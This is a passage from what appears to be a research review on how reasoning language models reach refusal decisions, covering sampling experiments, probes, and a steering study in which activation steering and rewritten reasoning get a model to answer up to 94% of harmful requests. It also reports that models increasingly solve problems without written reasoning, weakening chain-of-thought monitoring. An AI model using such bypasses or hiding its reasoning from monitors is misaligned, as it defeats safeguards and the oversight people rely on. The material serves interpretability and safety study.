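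For refusal, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the repeated-sampling test that the disposition argument calls for. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each request, each model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five final replies from each chain. They scored every reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance and compared how much the scores varied across all 25 replies with how much they varied among the five that shared a chain of thought.

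All 25 replies would match if the prompt settled the decision, whereas only those sharing a chain of thought would have to match if the reasoning settled it. Many requests produced the same refusal every time, particularly in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. But in all four models, fixing the chain of thought substantially reduced the variation on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of the scores fell to 0.003, so the reply was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

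The researchers then selected requests on which the reasoning clearly made the difference, requiring a standard deviation of at least 0.43 in the scores across all replies. If every score is 0 or 1, the less common outcome must occur in about a quarter of the replies or more. A probe at the end of the prompt could therefore predict the outcome correctly for at most around three quarters of the replies to such a request, however well it read the disposition.

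To locate the turning point, the researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, let the model continue ten times from there, and measured how much the outcomes still varied. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, the variation often disappeared after the first sentence. For one request about identity theft, the model complied almost fully in 15 continuations of an opening where it was trying to work out for itself how someone might commit the crime, but refused in all 15 continuations of an opening where someone was asking it how. The two openings mean nearly the same thing, but in the first the model writes as a curious person, and in the second as an assistant that has received a questionable request.

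The variation declined more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation may learn the form of deliberation without all of its function, though the two models also differ in size. The researchers selected these requests because the reasoning mattered, so the results don't show how often a first sentence settles the outcome in general.

### How written text carries a decision

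Apart from rounding, the prompt and the text so far determine everything a model computes before it samples the next token. So if one run ends in refusal and another from the same prompt ends in compliance, the cause must be in the tokens the model sampled, even if it is only an odd turn of phrase that no reader would take for a decision.

Once the text contains that trace, the model doesn't need to keep the decision in any particular activation. Suppose it responds to the burglary request by writing early on that it ought to decline, then writes 200 tokens about how to do so politely. The activation at a comma in the middle might contain nothing about refusal. When the model begins its reply, attention can retrieve the earlier sentence, and the model declines. A probe at the comma would miss a decision that was already settled, and ablating the refusal direction there would change nothing.

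Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured how much the text and the activations each contribute to refusal. They gave the same small DeepSeek model 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses, and steered it away from refusal under several conditions:

| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original | 39% |
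| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Off | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

When steered with its original reasoning in place, the model still refused 61% of the requests. When it could rewrite the reasoning under the same steering, it refused almost none. The last row is the most direct evidence that text can carry a decision. There, the model received the rewritten reasoning without steering, so only the words could transfer the effect, and it answered 48 of the 100 requests.

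The text and the steering also seem to reinforce each other. If steering alone changed 39% of the outcomes and the rewritten text alone changed 48%, and the two acted independently, together they would change

1 − (0.61 × 0.52) ≈ 68%

The actual figure was 94%. This comparison is rough because steering's effect varied between layers and some requests may be easy to change by either method.

Yang and colleagues take the rise from 39% to 70% as evidence that the original reasoning actively restores refusal. It may, but the comparison doesn't include a run with the reasoning removed and no steering, so it can't rule out that removing the reasoning weakened refusal by itself. They also computed their direction from refused harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, so it may partly represent harm. The experiment covers only one model, whose refusals can depend on a single opening sentence.

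Yamaguchi and colleagues' ablation results support the same conclusion. Removing a refusal direction made all four of their reasoning models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in models that answer immediately. The removal also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models is evidently harder to isolate in one direction.

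A probe on one token is a poor way to find a decision that depends on text spread over many tokens. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared two kinds of probe for predicting a model's final answer from points throughout its reasoning on MMLU, a test with four options per question. Linear probes on single tokens were right at most 31.85% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Probes that use attention to combine many tokens averaged 87.98%. The final answer was therefore often available early, but a single-token probe would have made the model seem undecided.

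Even the better probes sometimes showed the model changing its answer partway through its reasoning. On a question about Python, the reading favoured option B until the 38th step, then switched sharply to C just as the model wrote that it had realised something about Python 3. The text and the activations changed together, so the reasoning probably helped determine the answer. But a probe that combines many tokens can also draw on everything the model has written, so it needs a text-only baseline even more than a probe on one token does. The blackmail probe's reading late in the reasoning has the same weakness.

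### Reasoning that models do not write down

Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps, so less of what settles a decision may appear in their written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

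One of the institute's tests measures the hardest maths problems a model can solve with no written working. According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability partly to better text prediction during a model's initial training and partly to some changes in architecture. draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link to better prediction. It also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. Such a model can do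 more computation at the last prompt token, before it writes anything.

Pre-generation probes may therefore become more informative, because a model that can solve a logic problem before it writes a word has an answer at the end of the prompt, when a smaller model has only begun working on it. Stronger models may also make a choice partway through their output, while the text is about something else. A text-only baseline would do badly there, so a probe that did well would be better evidence of an unwritten decision than any of the late readings so far.

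Even if a model did more of its reasoning without writing it down, there would still be a limit on what a probe can read before the first token. If the same prompt leads to different actions in different runs, the difference must still come from the sampled tokens. But those tokens might mean little to a reader, because a random choice between two synonyms could change the result of the unwritten reasoning.

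Most of these probing studies used open models of at most 20 billion parameters, and none tested a model like GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from them how often the same results would occur in such a model. Cox and colleagues' logic task would be a good first test, because the probe was least accurate on it. If a stronger model solves the same problems equally well with and without written working, and gives the same answers in repeated runs, its answers should be readable at the end of the prompt, unless it holds them in a form that a linear probe can't read.
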